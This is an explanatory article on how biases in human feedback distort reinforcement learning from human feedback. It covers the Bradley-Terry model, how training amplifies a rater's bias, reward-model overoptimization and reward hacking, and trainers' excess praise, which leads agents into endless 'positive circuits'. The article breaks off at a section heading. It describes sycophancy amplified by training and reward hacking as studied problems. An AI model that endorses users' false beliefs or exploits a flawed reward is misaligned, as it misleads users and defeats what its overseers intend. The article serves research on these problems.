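# Biases in human feedback for reinforcement learning

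## How human judgments become a reward, and four ways they can be biased

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge what an AI system does, and the system learns to do more of what they judged well. Engineers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a well-kept kitchen. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists uses in robotics, games, image generation and language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in late 2026, traces the method's fame to the release of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

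Reinforcement learning from human feedback depends on people's judgments, which can be wrong. People often rate more kindly than they mean to, and they can mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Some errors cancel out over many judgments, but biases push judgments in the same direction each time, so collecting more judgments does not help. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts these biases into four kinds: distributional, contextual, complexity and temporal. How they distort learning depends on how a judgment is turned into a reward, the number a machine learns from.

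### Policy, reward and discount factor

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number for how good that step was. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less. A reward that arrives h steps from now is multiplied by γ^h, where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1.

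A kitchen robot can wipe the table beside it now for a reward of 1, or cross the room and load the dishwasher for a reward of 3 that arrives two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, loading the dishwasher is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.43 when the robot chooses, so the best policy is to cross the room. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth only 0.75, so the robot does better to wipe the table. The best policy also depends on the reward. If somebody had scored loading the dishwasher at 1.2 instead of 3, it would be worth only about 0.97 even with a discount factor of 0.9, and the robot would do better to wipe the table.

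In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer sets the numerical rewards in advance. This is hard to do well, and agents exploit the flaws. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. In RLHF, the agent starts without these rewards and has to estimate them from what people tell it.

### Ratings, comparisons and the reward model

Evaluative feedback is a person's judgment of behaviour that an agent has already shown. It is only one kind of human feedback; people can also tell an agent other things, such as what it should have done instead. Raters are people who judge a language model's outputs, and trainers are people who reward or punish an agent while it acts.

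Evaluative feedback comes in two main forms. In a rating, a person judges one behaviour on its own, with a thumbs up or a score from 1 to 5. In a comparison, the person sees two behaviours side by side and picks the better one. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be more consistent, because the second behaviour gives people a point of reference and there are few possible answers to choose from. Ratings also take more thought, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that people calibrate their scores poorly.

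A comparison doesn't record how much better the winner was. Casper and colleagues give an example where this matters. Answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but the rater notices their merit only 40% of the time and otherwise takes them to be worth nothing. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons, even though the rater gets an average value of 4 from B. Some interfaces let raters record how strong their preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" to "B much better", and an eight-point version that rules out ties, but the projects that used the eight-point scale still reduced the ratings to a plain A or B before training. Lambert also points out that the preferred answer need not be correct, because the rater only has to prefer it to the other answer.

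For language models, developers usually start with a model that can already follow instructions, draw pairs of answers from it, and have raters mark the one they prefer in each pair. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that its answers score highly with the reward model. They often repeat the process with fresh comparisons of the adjusted model's answers.

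The link between a score and a choice is nearly always the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of being chosen. If A's reward is one point higher, A has a 73% chance, and if it is two points higher, an 88% chance. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. It does this by minimising the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the formula assigns to the answer the rater chose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the differences count, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt would change nothing.

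Once the reward model exists, it can score any answer, including answers that no person has ever read. That is its great convenience and also the danger in it. The developers therefore train the policy to maximise

expected r(answer) − λ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and λ sets the price of departing. The starting model at least writes sensible prose, so the penalty keeps the policy near territory where the reward model saw real comparisons. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which language models trained without the penalty often drifted into nonsense.

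### The noisily rational rater

The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that the rater has a fixed reward in mind, usually picks the answer with more of it, and makes more mistakes when the two answers are close in reward. Researchers call such a person noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution from physics that has the same form. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) give the general version, in which a rationality parameter β multiplies the difference in rewards. At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. As β grows, the rater picks the worse answer less often, until they almost never do. Researchers usually fix one β for all raters and comparisons. Horter, Markham and colleagues point out that this treats each departure from the reward as random noise when it may be a systematic bias.

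*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, lists three further assumptions behind the formula: a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; one number captures everything the rater cares about; and each comparison is independent of the others, regardless of who made it. The guide adds that real data often violate these assumptions.

Few people defend this model as an accurate account of human psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating it as a local approximation, in which the reward stands for whatever aspects of an answer the raters used to judge the examples they saw. This reading is sensible, but it is also a considerable concession, because if the raters judged by length, the reward stands for length.

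Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, want the theory replaced, arguing that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic. It has to be personal because a conscientious user may well judge an agent differently from a careless one, and a novice can judge some things reliably but not others. It has to be contextual because a doctor is likely to weigh an AI system's output more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. It has to be dynamic because people learn what the system can do or get tired as they work, and the models in common use don't account for these changes. Lindner and El-Assady later joined Metz in drawing up the four kinds of bias, so the two papers are not independent.

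Lindner and El-Assady's position paper poses eighteen research questions and reports no experiment. They make a good case that the usual model leaves things out, but they don't show how much the omissions matter. The closest they come to citing a measurement is B-Pref, a benchmark with simulated raters who make mistakes, skip some comparisons or give too much weight to what they saw last. Learning methods perform worse when raters behave like this, but Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge that the simulations are not based on human data. They also say the simple model has survived because it makes learning tractable. A richer model of the rater has more unknowns to estimate from the same feedback.

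### Bias, noise and the correct reward

A numerical example shows how noise differs from bias. Suppose a short answer has a true value of 1.0 and a padded one 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters who respond to quality alone will choose the short answer in 62% of comparisons. The other 38% of choices are noise, which the formula accounts for, so the reward model recovers the true gap of 0.5 given enough comparisons.

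Now suppose that length impresses the raters and adds 0.8 to how good the padded answer seems. The padded answer then seems worth 1.3, which is 0.3 more than the short answer, and the short answer wins only 43% of the time. After 100 comparisons, that figure has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the short answer's losses could still be due to chance. After 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a point, and the reward model has a precise but false estimate that the padded answer is better by 0.3. The extra 9,900 comparisons reduced the noise without changing the bias.

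Metz and colleagues distinguish noise from bias by treating precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback. Researchers can estimate noise by asking people the same question several times and seeing how much the answers vary. This repetition does not reveal bias, which is hard to measure without an outside reference.

Agreement between raters doesn't show that their judgments are unbiased, either. Casper and colleagues collect figures from three well-known language-model projects, in which raters agreed with each other or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time. Two raters may disagree because one was careless, or because they want different things. They may also agree because they share a bias, as in a famous example from psychology that Horter and colleagues recall. People read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice.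 Most of them then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Linda's case has a right answer, but much of what raters judge does not obviously have one. To call a judgment biased, we need a reference to compare it with. In an experiment, researchers can use a known reward, such as a game's score, and measure how far the feedback strays from it. Horter and colleagues instead use the preference a person would express without the bias, and they say they assume such a preference exists. A third possible reference is what a whole population wants. Casper and colleagues doubt that any single reward function can represent that, and note that the standard methods treat disagreement between people as noise, so the majority wins.

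Metz and colleagues add the caveat to their framework that in many scenarios a true reward function might not exist, especially where the only test is subjective and possibly inconsistent preference, as in matters of taste. They also acknowledge a long-running dispute over whether people have anything like an internal reward model. The caveat doesn't matter for an arithmetic problem, but it does for a poem, where saying that raters are biased towards ornament may only mean that they like ornament more than the critic does. A claim of bias therefore needs to name the standard it is measured against.

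### Four kinds of bias

Metz and colleagues describe four kinds of bias under unbiasedness, one of seven qualities they look for in feedback. The first, distributional bias, is a skew in how the feedback values are spread. Their example is asymmetry, the tendency of people who rate behaviour to give more positive than negative feedback.

Contextual bias occurs when circumstances other than the quality of what is being judged affect the judgment. For example, a passenger may rate a bus driver lower on a day when rain slowed traffic across the city, even though the driver drove as well as usual.

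Complexity bias is a preference for longer, more elaborate or more expert-sounding outputs beyond what their quality warrants. Metz and colleagues call it prominent in large language models. Temporal bias makes feedback on the same behaviour vary with the order of presentation, earlier judgments or the stage of the interaction. For example, a mediocre singer may get a higher mark when auditioning right after a bad one.

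The list comes from a literature survey. The group began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on human feedback in reinforcement learning, and then searched by keyword for work published from 2008 to 2024. The final survey covered 141 papers. Four contributors discussed the categories, with one open session for six experts. They mainly aimed to classify types of feedback. They gave each kind of bias a few sentences and some citations, and did not measure any of them. They required their scheme to cover every type of feedback in the papers they read, but did not require the list to cover every bias.

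The four kinds of bias also overlap. The influence of earlier judgments on later ones appears twice in the paper, as temporal bias and as a form of dependence on context. A tired rater who approves long answers without reading them at the end of a shift shows both temporal and complexity bias. The Linda problem does not clearly fit any of the four kinds. People favour the more detailed answer, which suggests complexity bias, but the detail misleads them by making a better story, not by looking thorough. The four kinds are useful as places to look for errors, but not every error belongs to exactly one of them.

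### What human judgment does in training today

In early 2023, people mostly meant RLHF when they talked about the later training of a language model. In the November 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert calls it just one part of that training. Developers first teach the model the format of instructions and answers. Preference training, which includes RLHF, then mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. The newest part is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Lambert explains that for these tasks, the reward model can be replaced by a simple scoring function that gives a positive reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so the reward doesn't depend on whether a rater likes the answer.

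Where no such check exists, judgments are still the main source of the reward, but they can take forms other than plain comparisons and can come from AI models as well as people. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of methods for assessing quality, names two dominant forms of supervision for these domains: preferences between answers, and rubrics, which list criteria an answer should meet. It cites work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on preferences. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use no human data and instead have another AI model compare answers or use an existing reward model. How the leading developers divide the work between people and models is not publicly known. As of 2026, no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected.

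People still take part. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two reports on OpenAI. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) found that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve the company's models. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that thousands of contractors help improve the models, and that several had lost the work because they used AI to do it. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that outsourcing to chatbots defeats the purpose of human oversight. It also means that some labels a developer pays for as human may come from a model. A model used in place of a human rater may also have the rater's biases. Horter and colleagues cite studies in which language models took on human cognitive biases, some during their first training on text and some during later fine-tuning.

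## Which errors in feedback survive training

An error in a label from a person, or from a model standing in for one, matters only if it changes what the trained policy does. Many errors don't, because they cancel within a comparison or average out over thousands of them. With the Bradley-Terry model, we can trace an error from the label to the reward to the policy and calculate how large its effect on the policy is.

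### From label to reward

Suppose raters respond to the quality q of an answer, and also to a feature f that has nothing to do with quality, such as length. The Bradley-Terry formula is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing, because the log-odds equal the difference in reward. For these raters,

log-odds(A beats B) = [q(A) − q(B)] + λ × [f(A) − f(B)]

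The number λ is how much one unit of the feature sways the raters, measured on the same scale as quality. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses the same kind of equation, with a separate λ for each rater.

Suppose the better answer in a pair leads by 1 in quality, the worse answer has 2 more units of the feature, and λ is 0.6. The log-odds of choosing the better answer are 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.2, so raters choose it 45% of the time. Unbiased raters would choose it 73% of the time. Collecting more labels doesn't change the 45%, and a reward model that fits the choices perfectly scores the worse answer 0.2 higher.

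The choices would not reveal the bias either, because the same labels could come from raters who share a bias toward the feature or from raters who are right to value it. Lowering every rater's λ by the same amount and adding that amount to the feature's true value leaves the probability of each choice unchanged. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity remains for any set of votes.

Comparing two answers removes errors that affect both equally. If a generous rater adds c to the value of every answer, A seems worth q(A) + c and B seems worth q(B) + c, so the c cancels in the difference. The effect of a good mood or an appealing prompt also cancels if it raises both answers equally. Separate ratings keep these errors, so if a generous rater scores A and a strict rater scores B, A can score higher even though B is better. A comparison doesn't remove the effect of a mood that makes cheerful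 answers in particular more appealing, because that mood raises the more cheerful answer more than the other.

Careless mistakes shrink the better answer's measured lead, but they don't favour either answer. If unbiased raters pick at random without reading in a fifth of comparisons, the better answer wins 68% of the time instead of 73%, and its lead in the reward model's scores falls from 1 to 0.78. Developers need more labels to be sure of the smaller lead, but random picking alone can't reverse it.

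Biases that differ from rater to rater also partly cancel. The policy has no information about who gave a label, so, as Ferrara and colleagues show, it can learn only the part of the bias that raters share. That part can be large. For example, Casper and colleagues note that instructing raters to choose text that meets certain constraints can lead raters in general to prefer evasive answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters may also share the strain of working under the same poor conditions on the same distressing material. They have no data showing that such strain alters preferences, and nobody has measured how strongly raters' errors correlate. In their hypothetical example, 1,000 raters give one label each, in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. Those labels carry about as much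 information as 48 independent ones. This correlation makes noise average out more slowly but doesn't change the size of a shared bias.

### From reward to policy

Developers then train the policy on this reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. From here on, β stands for the price of moving away, and λ only for the raters' bias. For a given prompt, the policy gives each answer y a probability π(y), the starting model gives it π₀(y), and training aims to maximise

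Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. At the maximum, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. The gain from adding probability to answer y is r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)] − β, so this quantity has to be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

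The best policy under the penalty is therefore the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the normalizing constant Z. Adding a constant to every reward changes only Z, so it does no harm when a model gives one answer and stops, though it can when an agent receives the constant at every step of a task.

A bonus that goes to only some answers is much more dangerous than one that goes to all of them. When β is 0.5, a spurious bonus of 0.5 multiplies an answer's odds by e^(0.5/0.5), or about 2.7. When β is 0.1, the same bonus multiplies them by e^5, or about 148. If all other rewards are equal, an answer that started with a 1% share ends with just under 3% in the first case and 60% in the second.

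The same thing happens to the earlier pair, in which biased raters chose the better answer 45% of the time. Suppose the starting model gives only these two answers, equally often. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the better answer 45% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. With β = 0.5, the figure falls to 40%, and with β = 0.1 to 12%. With unbiased raters, the policy with β = 0.1 would have given the better answer more than 99.9% of the time.

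Training can amplify even a slight bias in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider a case in which a fifth of the labels come from raters whose condition makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. Across all labels, the chance that this kind of answer is preferred rises from 50% to 53%, which adds 0.12 to the reward difference. With β = 0.1, that more than triples the odds that the trained model gives this kind of answer.

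Ferrara and colleagues tested the amplification by planting a bias. They signed each answer in a public dataset with a first name that signals gender and race, and simulated 60 raters who voted on pairs of answers. On average, these raters favoured women's names by about 1 in log-odds, enough to win roughly 70% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, then raised the share of answers that the model signed with a woman's name from half to 96%. A model sixteen times as large ended up at 97%.

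Their results with real raters were less dramatic. The 227 raters in one dataset preferred answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, at log-odds of 0.98, a preference about as strong as the planted bias. Yet DPO raised the share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, a change within the margin of error. The model had still learned some of the preference, because the rewards implied by its probabilities predicted the raters' choices better when the two answers differed in formatting. The exponential formula describes the end point of perfect optimisation, and actual training may stop well short of it.

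The usual checks on a reward model can miss a bias that affects only rare answers. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with a 49% share each, and the better one has the higher reward. The third has a 2% share and is the least acceptable, but a spurious part of the reward gives it the highest score. The reward model ranks the two common answers correctly, so checking it on typical answers doesn't reveal the error. Training then moves probability to the rare answer.

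### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the exponential formula to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what the user believes even when it is false. Earlier studies had found that some kinds of sycophancy increase after RLHF, but had not established which step caused the increase.

Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under the exponential policy, training changes the rate of agreement by

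Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together across the starting model's answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than corrections. If β is large, training changes the policy only a little, and agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

If β is small, a few very high scores can determine whether training makes a behaviour more common. Suppose every correction earns a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0 and the other 10% earn 2, so that agreeing answers average only 0.2. If the starting model agrees half the time, training with β = 0.5 lowers that to 46%, but training with β = 0.25 raises it to 85%, because the exponential gives most of the weight to the few agreeing answers that earn 2. A developer who saw agreement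 fall under light training could not assume that it would keep falling.

Shapira and colleagues add that a starting model confident of the facts almost never endorses a false belief, so training has little agreement to amplify. This offers some protection, but less when β is small, because a large enough bonus can raise an answer's share from 1% to 60%.

They trace the reward gap to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the average reward gap equals the raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer. This average can be negative even when most votes favor agreement. If agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth, they win 54% overall, but their average log-odds are slightly negative, so light training would reduce agreement.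 If raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, a positive gap is guaranteed only when their lean towards agreement exceeds an allowance for the reward model's errors.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers meant to endorse the user's mistake and 64 meant to correct it, and scored them with public reward models. The correcting answers scored higher on average on most prompts, but the endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

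They then drew N answers per prompt from an ordinary instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. A larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the step from labels to reward, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure the biases of the raters behind those reward models. For that step they rely on their proof and on earlier findings that raters tend to prefer agreement. They also acknowledge that their theory assumes perfect optimisation and unlimited comparisons, neither of which real training has.

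### Overoptimization when the labels are right

A policy can go wrong even if its raters have no bias. The classic measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models. As they optimised a policy against a smaller model, that model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, an effect they called overoptimization.

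If d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-N

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a governs the early gains, b governs the later decline, and both can depend on the smaller reward model's size and training data. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalising divergence made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

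Overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this and finds that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fits it well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a clean rule for the effect of more data, which Gao and colleagues had not found. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K passes roughly log M, moving the policy further brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gain followed √log M closely. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about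 40%. The trend also held when Bradley-Terry noise flipped 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was a little looser.

In both sets of gold-model experiments, the gold score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out another source of overoptimization, in which people choose answers that only appear to match what they want. More labels help with the problem they measured by bringing the reward model closer to the gold model. But if the raters are biased, more labels bring the reward model closer to their biased judgment. The raters' approval could then rise throughout training while quality fell, and tracking approval alone would not reveal the decline.

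### When a bias is harmless

A bias in the reward is harmless if it does not change the ranking of the behaviours that the policy can reach. In the earlier pair, a λ of 0.4 instead of 0.6 would leave the better answer ahead by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so a policy that always gave the answer with the higher reward would still choose correctly. A bias also has no effect if every answer the policy can reach has the same amount of the feature. The same is true if the answers it favours have zero probability under the starting model, since reweighting cannot raise a probability from zero.

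*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a learned reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A reward that omits only the kitchen is not hackable, because any change that raises it leaves at least as many rooms clean. A reward that also omits the bedroom is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true value.

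This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the reward that omits only the kitchen, cleaning the attic on half the days earns an average of 0.5 a day, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns nothing. Yet under the true reward, cleaning the kitchen every day is worth twice as much as cleaning the attic on half the days. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all randomised policies are available, a reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal.

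According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a finite set of policies always allows an unhackable reward that differs from the true one in more than scale, as long as the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) do not all lie on one line. The paper adds this condition to correct a result by Skalse and colleagues.

A language model samples its answers at random, so a biased reward will rarely meet the strict condition. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is very cautious. A reward fails it by ranking any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never move from one to the other.

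When training penalizes departures from the starting model, a bias can still do some harm even if the ranking of answers stays correct. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the exponential policy depends on the size of the rewards, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different policies. In the example, with λ = 0.4, β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the policy gives the better answer 88% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% without the bias. Lowering β would close most of that gap but would also strengthen the effect of any bias large enough to reverse a ranking.

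## Trainers who give more praise than punishment

Trainers tend to give more praise than punishment, which Metz and colleagues use as their example of distributional bias. Such generosity does little harm when a rater compares two answers, because it raises both and cancels out. But a trainer who rewards an agent live has no second behaviour to compare. The trainer rewards each step separately and the agent adds up the rewards, so the excess praise accumulates. If the agent plans far enough ahead, this excess can keep it from ever finishing its task.

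### Sophie's Kitchen

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal measured this tendency in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006) by asking 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen, pick objects up, put them down and use them on one another. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with an automatic reward of −1.

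People could train Sophie only by sending rewards between −1 and 1, dragging the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one. Sophie learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. This standard method keeps an estimate of the total future reward from each action in each situation. People trained for as long as they liked and earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie then baked alone. All but one of them succeeded.

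On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most people already gave mostly positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counts against the researchers' first explanation, that Sophie had simply earned more praise as it improved. Knox and Stone report in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012) that 16 of the 18 people gave mostly positive rewards in that first quarter.

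Some of this praise was meant to guide what Sophie did next. People could attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, and the researchers used these clicks to work out what people meant. For eight people, fewer than half of these rewards were for the object Sophie had just used, as ordinary rewards would be. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. Sophie's learning program could not interpret a reward as a hint, so it counted the reward as praise for whatever had just happened. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* compares this habit to the alarm in a person's voice when a child is walking towards a dangerous street but has not yet reached it.

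In a second paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal changed the learner so that it could use guidance, and it learned better. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a later article by the pair, reports that guidance reduced the number of actions by 39%.

The guidance makes the 69.8% harder to interpret, because an early positive reward may have been a hint about the next action rather than approval of a bad one. Without a count of how many of Sophie's early actions deserved praise, the figure also shows only that trainers leaned toward praise, not how far they departed from a fair judgment. Knox and Stone have clearer evidence from two earlier experiments. They added up the rewards that 27 people gave to agents learning Tetris and 19 people gave to agents learning to drive a simulated car up a hill. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive reward than negative, and the other gave equal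 amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game.

The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had also expected feedback to decrease as the novelty wore off. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one reward for every action. In interviews, people said they had come to realise that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie did not react to it immediately. This increase suits Q-learning poorly, because Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

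### Encouragement, or punishment that seems to fail

Thomaz and colleagues offer two explanations for why trainers gave more praise than punishment. Trainers may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and some said they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have stopped using punishment because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent lowers its estimate of an action's value when it receives a negative reward, but it may not visibly change what it does next, so a trainer could easily conclude that it was ignoring the punishment.

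Some later evidence supports the first explanation. In another version of the game, people could direct a reward at Sophie itself as well as at the state of the kitchen, and according to MacQuarrie this evened out the positive and negative rewards. We would expect this if some of the extra praise had been encouragement that people had no separate way to give.

Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, tested whether a cuter robot gets more praise. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm trying to move a plush toy to a target, and pressed one key to praise it and another to criticise it. A tablet displayed the robot's face, which was either cute, with large, low-set eyes, or plainer. On average, people gave the cute robot 2.65 times as much praise as criticism, compared with 1.71 times for the plain one.

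The difference between the faces may be due to chance (p = 0.061, one-sided test). People also gave a higher overall rating to whichever robot they saw first, and the gripper broke partway through the study. The lean toward praise appeared with both faces, although half of the recordings showed clear failures. The researchers had told people that their feedback would be processed later, so nobody could have given up on criticism because the robot failed to respond. Many participants seemed to feel for both robots, and some encouraged them aloud. These observations fit the encouragement explanation better than the other explanation, though a recording of a failure can still contain moves that deserve praise.

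### TAMER and VI-TAMER

Whether giving more praise than punishment does any harm depends on how the agent uses the rewards. In Knox and Stone's method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the agent learns only from the trainer's feedback, in three steps.

TAMER first divides each reward among the actions taken a fraction of a second earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It then fits a model R(s, a) that predicts how much reward the trainer would give for action a in situation s. This model learns from the rewards themselves rather than from comparisons, so if a trainer gives more praise than punishment, the model's predictions also lean positive. Finally, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward and ignores later rewards, which means its discount factor is 0.

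VI-TAMER keeps the first two steps and replaces the third with planning. Knox and Stone introduced it in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013). It assigns each situation s a value V(s), the discounted total of the rewards the agent can expect from there on, and keeps updating it by the rule

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γ V(s′)]

where s′ is the situation that action a leads to. (If an action can have several outcomes, the rule averages over them.) The program has to know where each action leads. In Knox and Stone's experiments it updated every situation about 40 times for each step the agent took, which kept the agent's behaviour close to the best possible for the current reward model. If the agent then failed at the task, the fault lay in what it was maximising, because it was maximising it well.

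Most other projects that used human rewards had given little weight to distant rewards. Discount factors are rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the rewards, but Knox and Stone found that projects using human rewards had chosen lower ones, such as the 0.75 in Sophie's Kitchen. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only five milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for 13% of its value. Knox and Stone were the first to point out this pattern, and they thought it arose because trainers give more praise than punishment.

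### Positive circuits

Suppose a robot stands one step from its goal. Entering the goal earns +1 and ends the task. Stepping away earns −0.6, because the trainer disapproves, and stepping back earns +1, because the trainer is pleased to see the robot return. If the robot steps away, steps back and then enters, its discounted total is

−0.6 + γ + γ²

Entering at once is worth 1, so the detour is better when γ² + γ is greater than 1.6, which happens when γ is above about 0.86. After the detour, the robot is back where it started and faces the same choice, so it makes the detour again and never finishes. The value of pacing back and forth forever is (γ − 0.6) / (1 − γ²).

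| Discount factor | Enter now | One detour, then enter | Pace forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 0.86 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.58 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.37 | 19.60 |

Knox and Stone call this a positive circuit, a loop of behaviour whose total human reward is positive. Every reward in it has the right sign, positive for correct moves and negative for wrong ones, so a robot that maximized only its next reward would go straight to the goal.

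A slight bias toward praise is enough to cause this problem. If every reward in the example is lowered by 0.2, entering and stepping back each earn 0.8 and stepping away earns −0.8. A step away and a step back then cancel out before discounting, and the detour earns less than entering directly at any discount factor below 1. Adding a positive constant c to every reward gives an agent that finishes after n steps an extra c(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ). This extra grows with n, so it rewards the agent for delaying the finish.

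The trainer could solve the problem with a large enough reward at the goal if the discount factor is below 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the goal reward would have to be above 1.58. At 0.99, it would have to be above 19.6, about twenty times the reward for an ordinary good step. At a discount factor of 1, the total reward for pacing forever is unlimited, so no goal reward is large enough.

### Agents that never reach the goal

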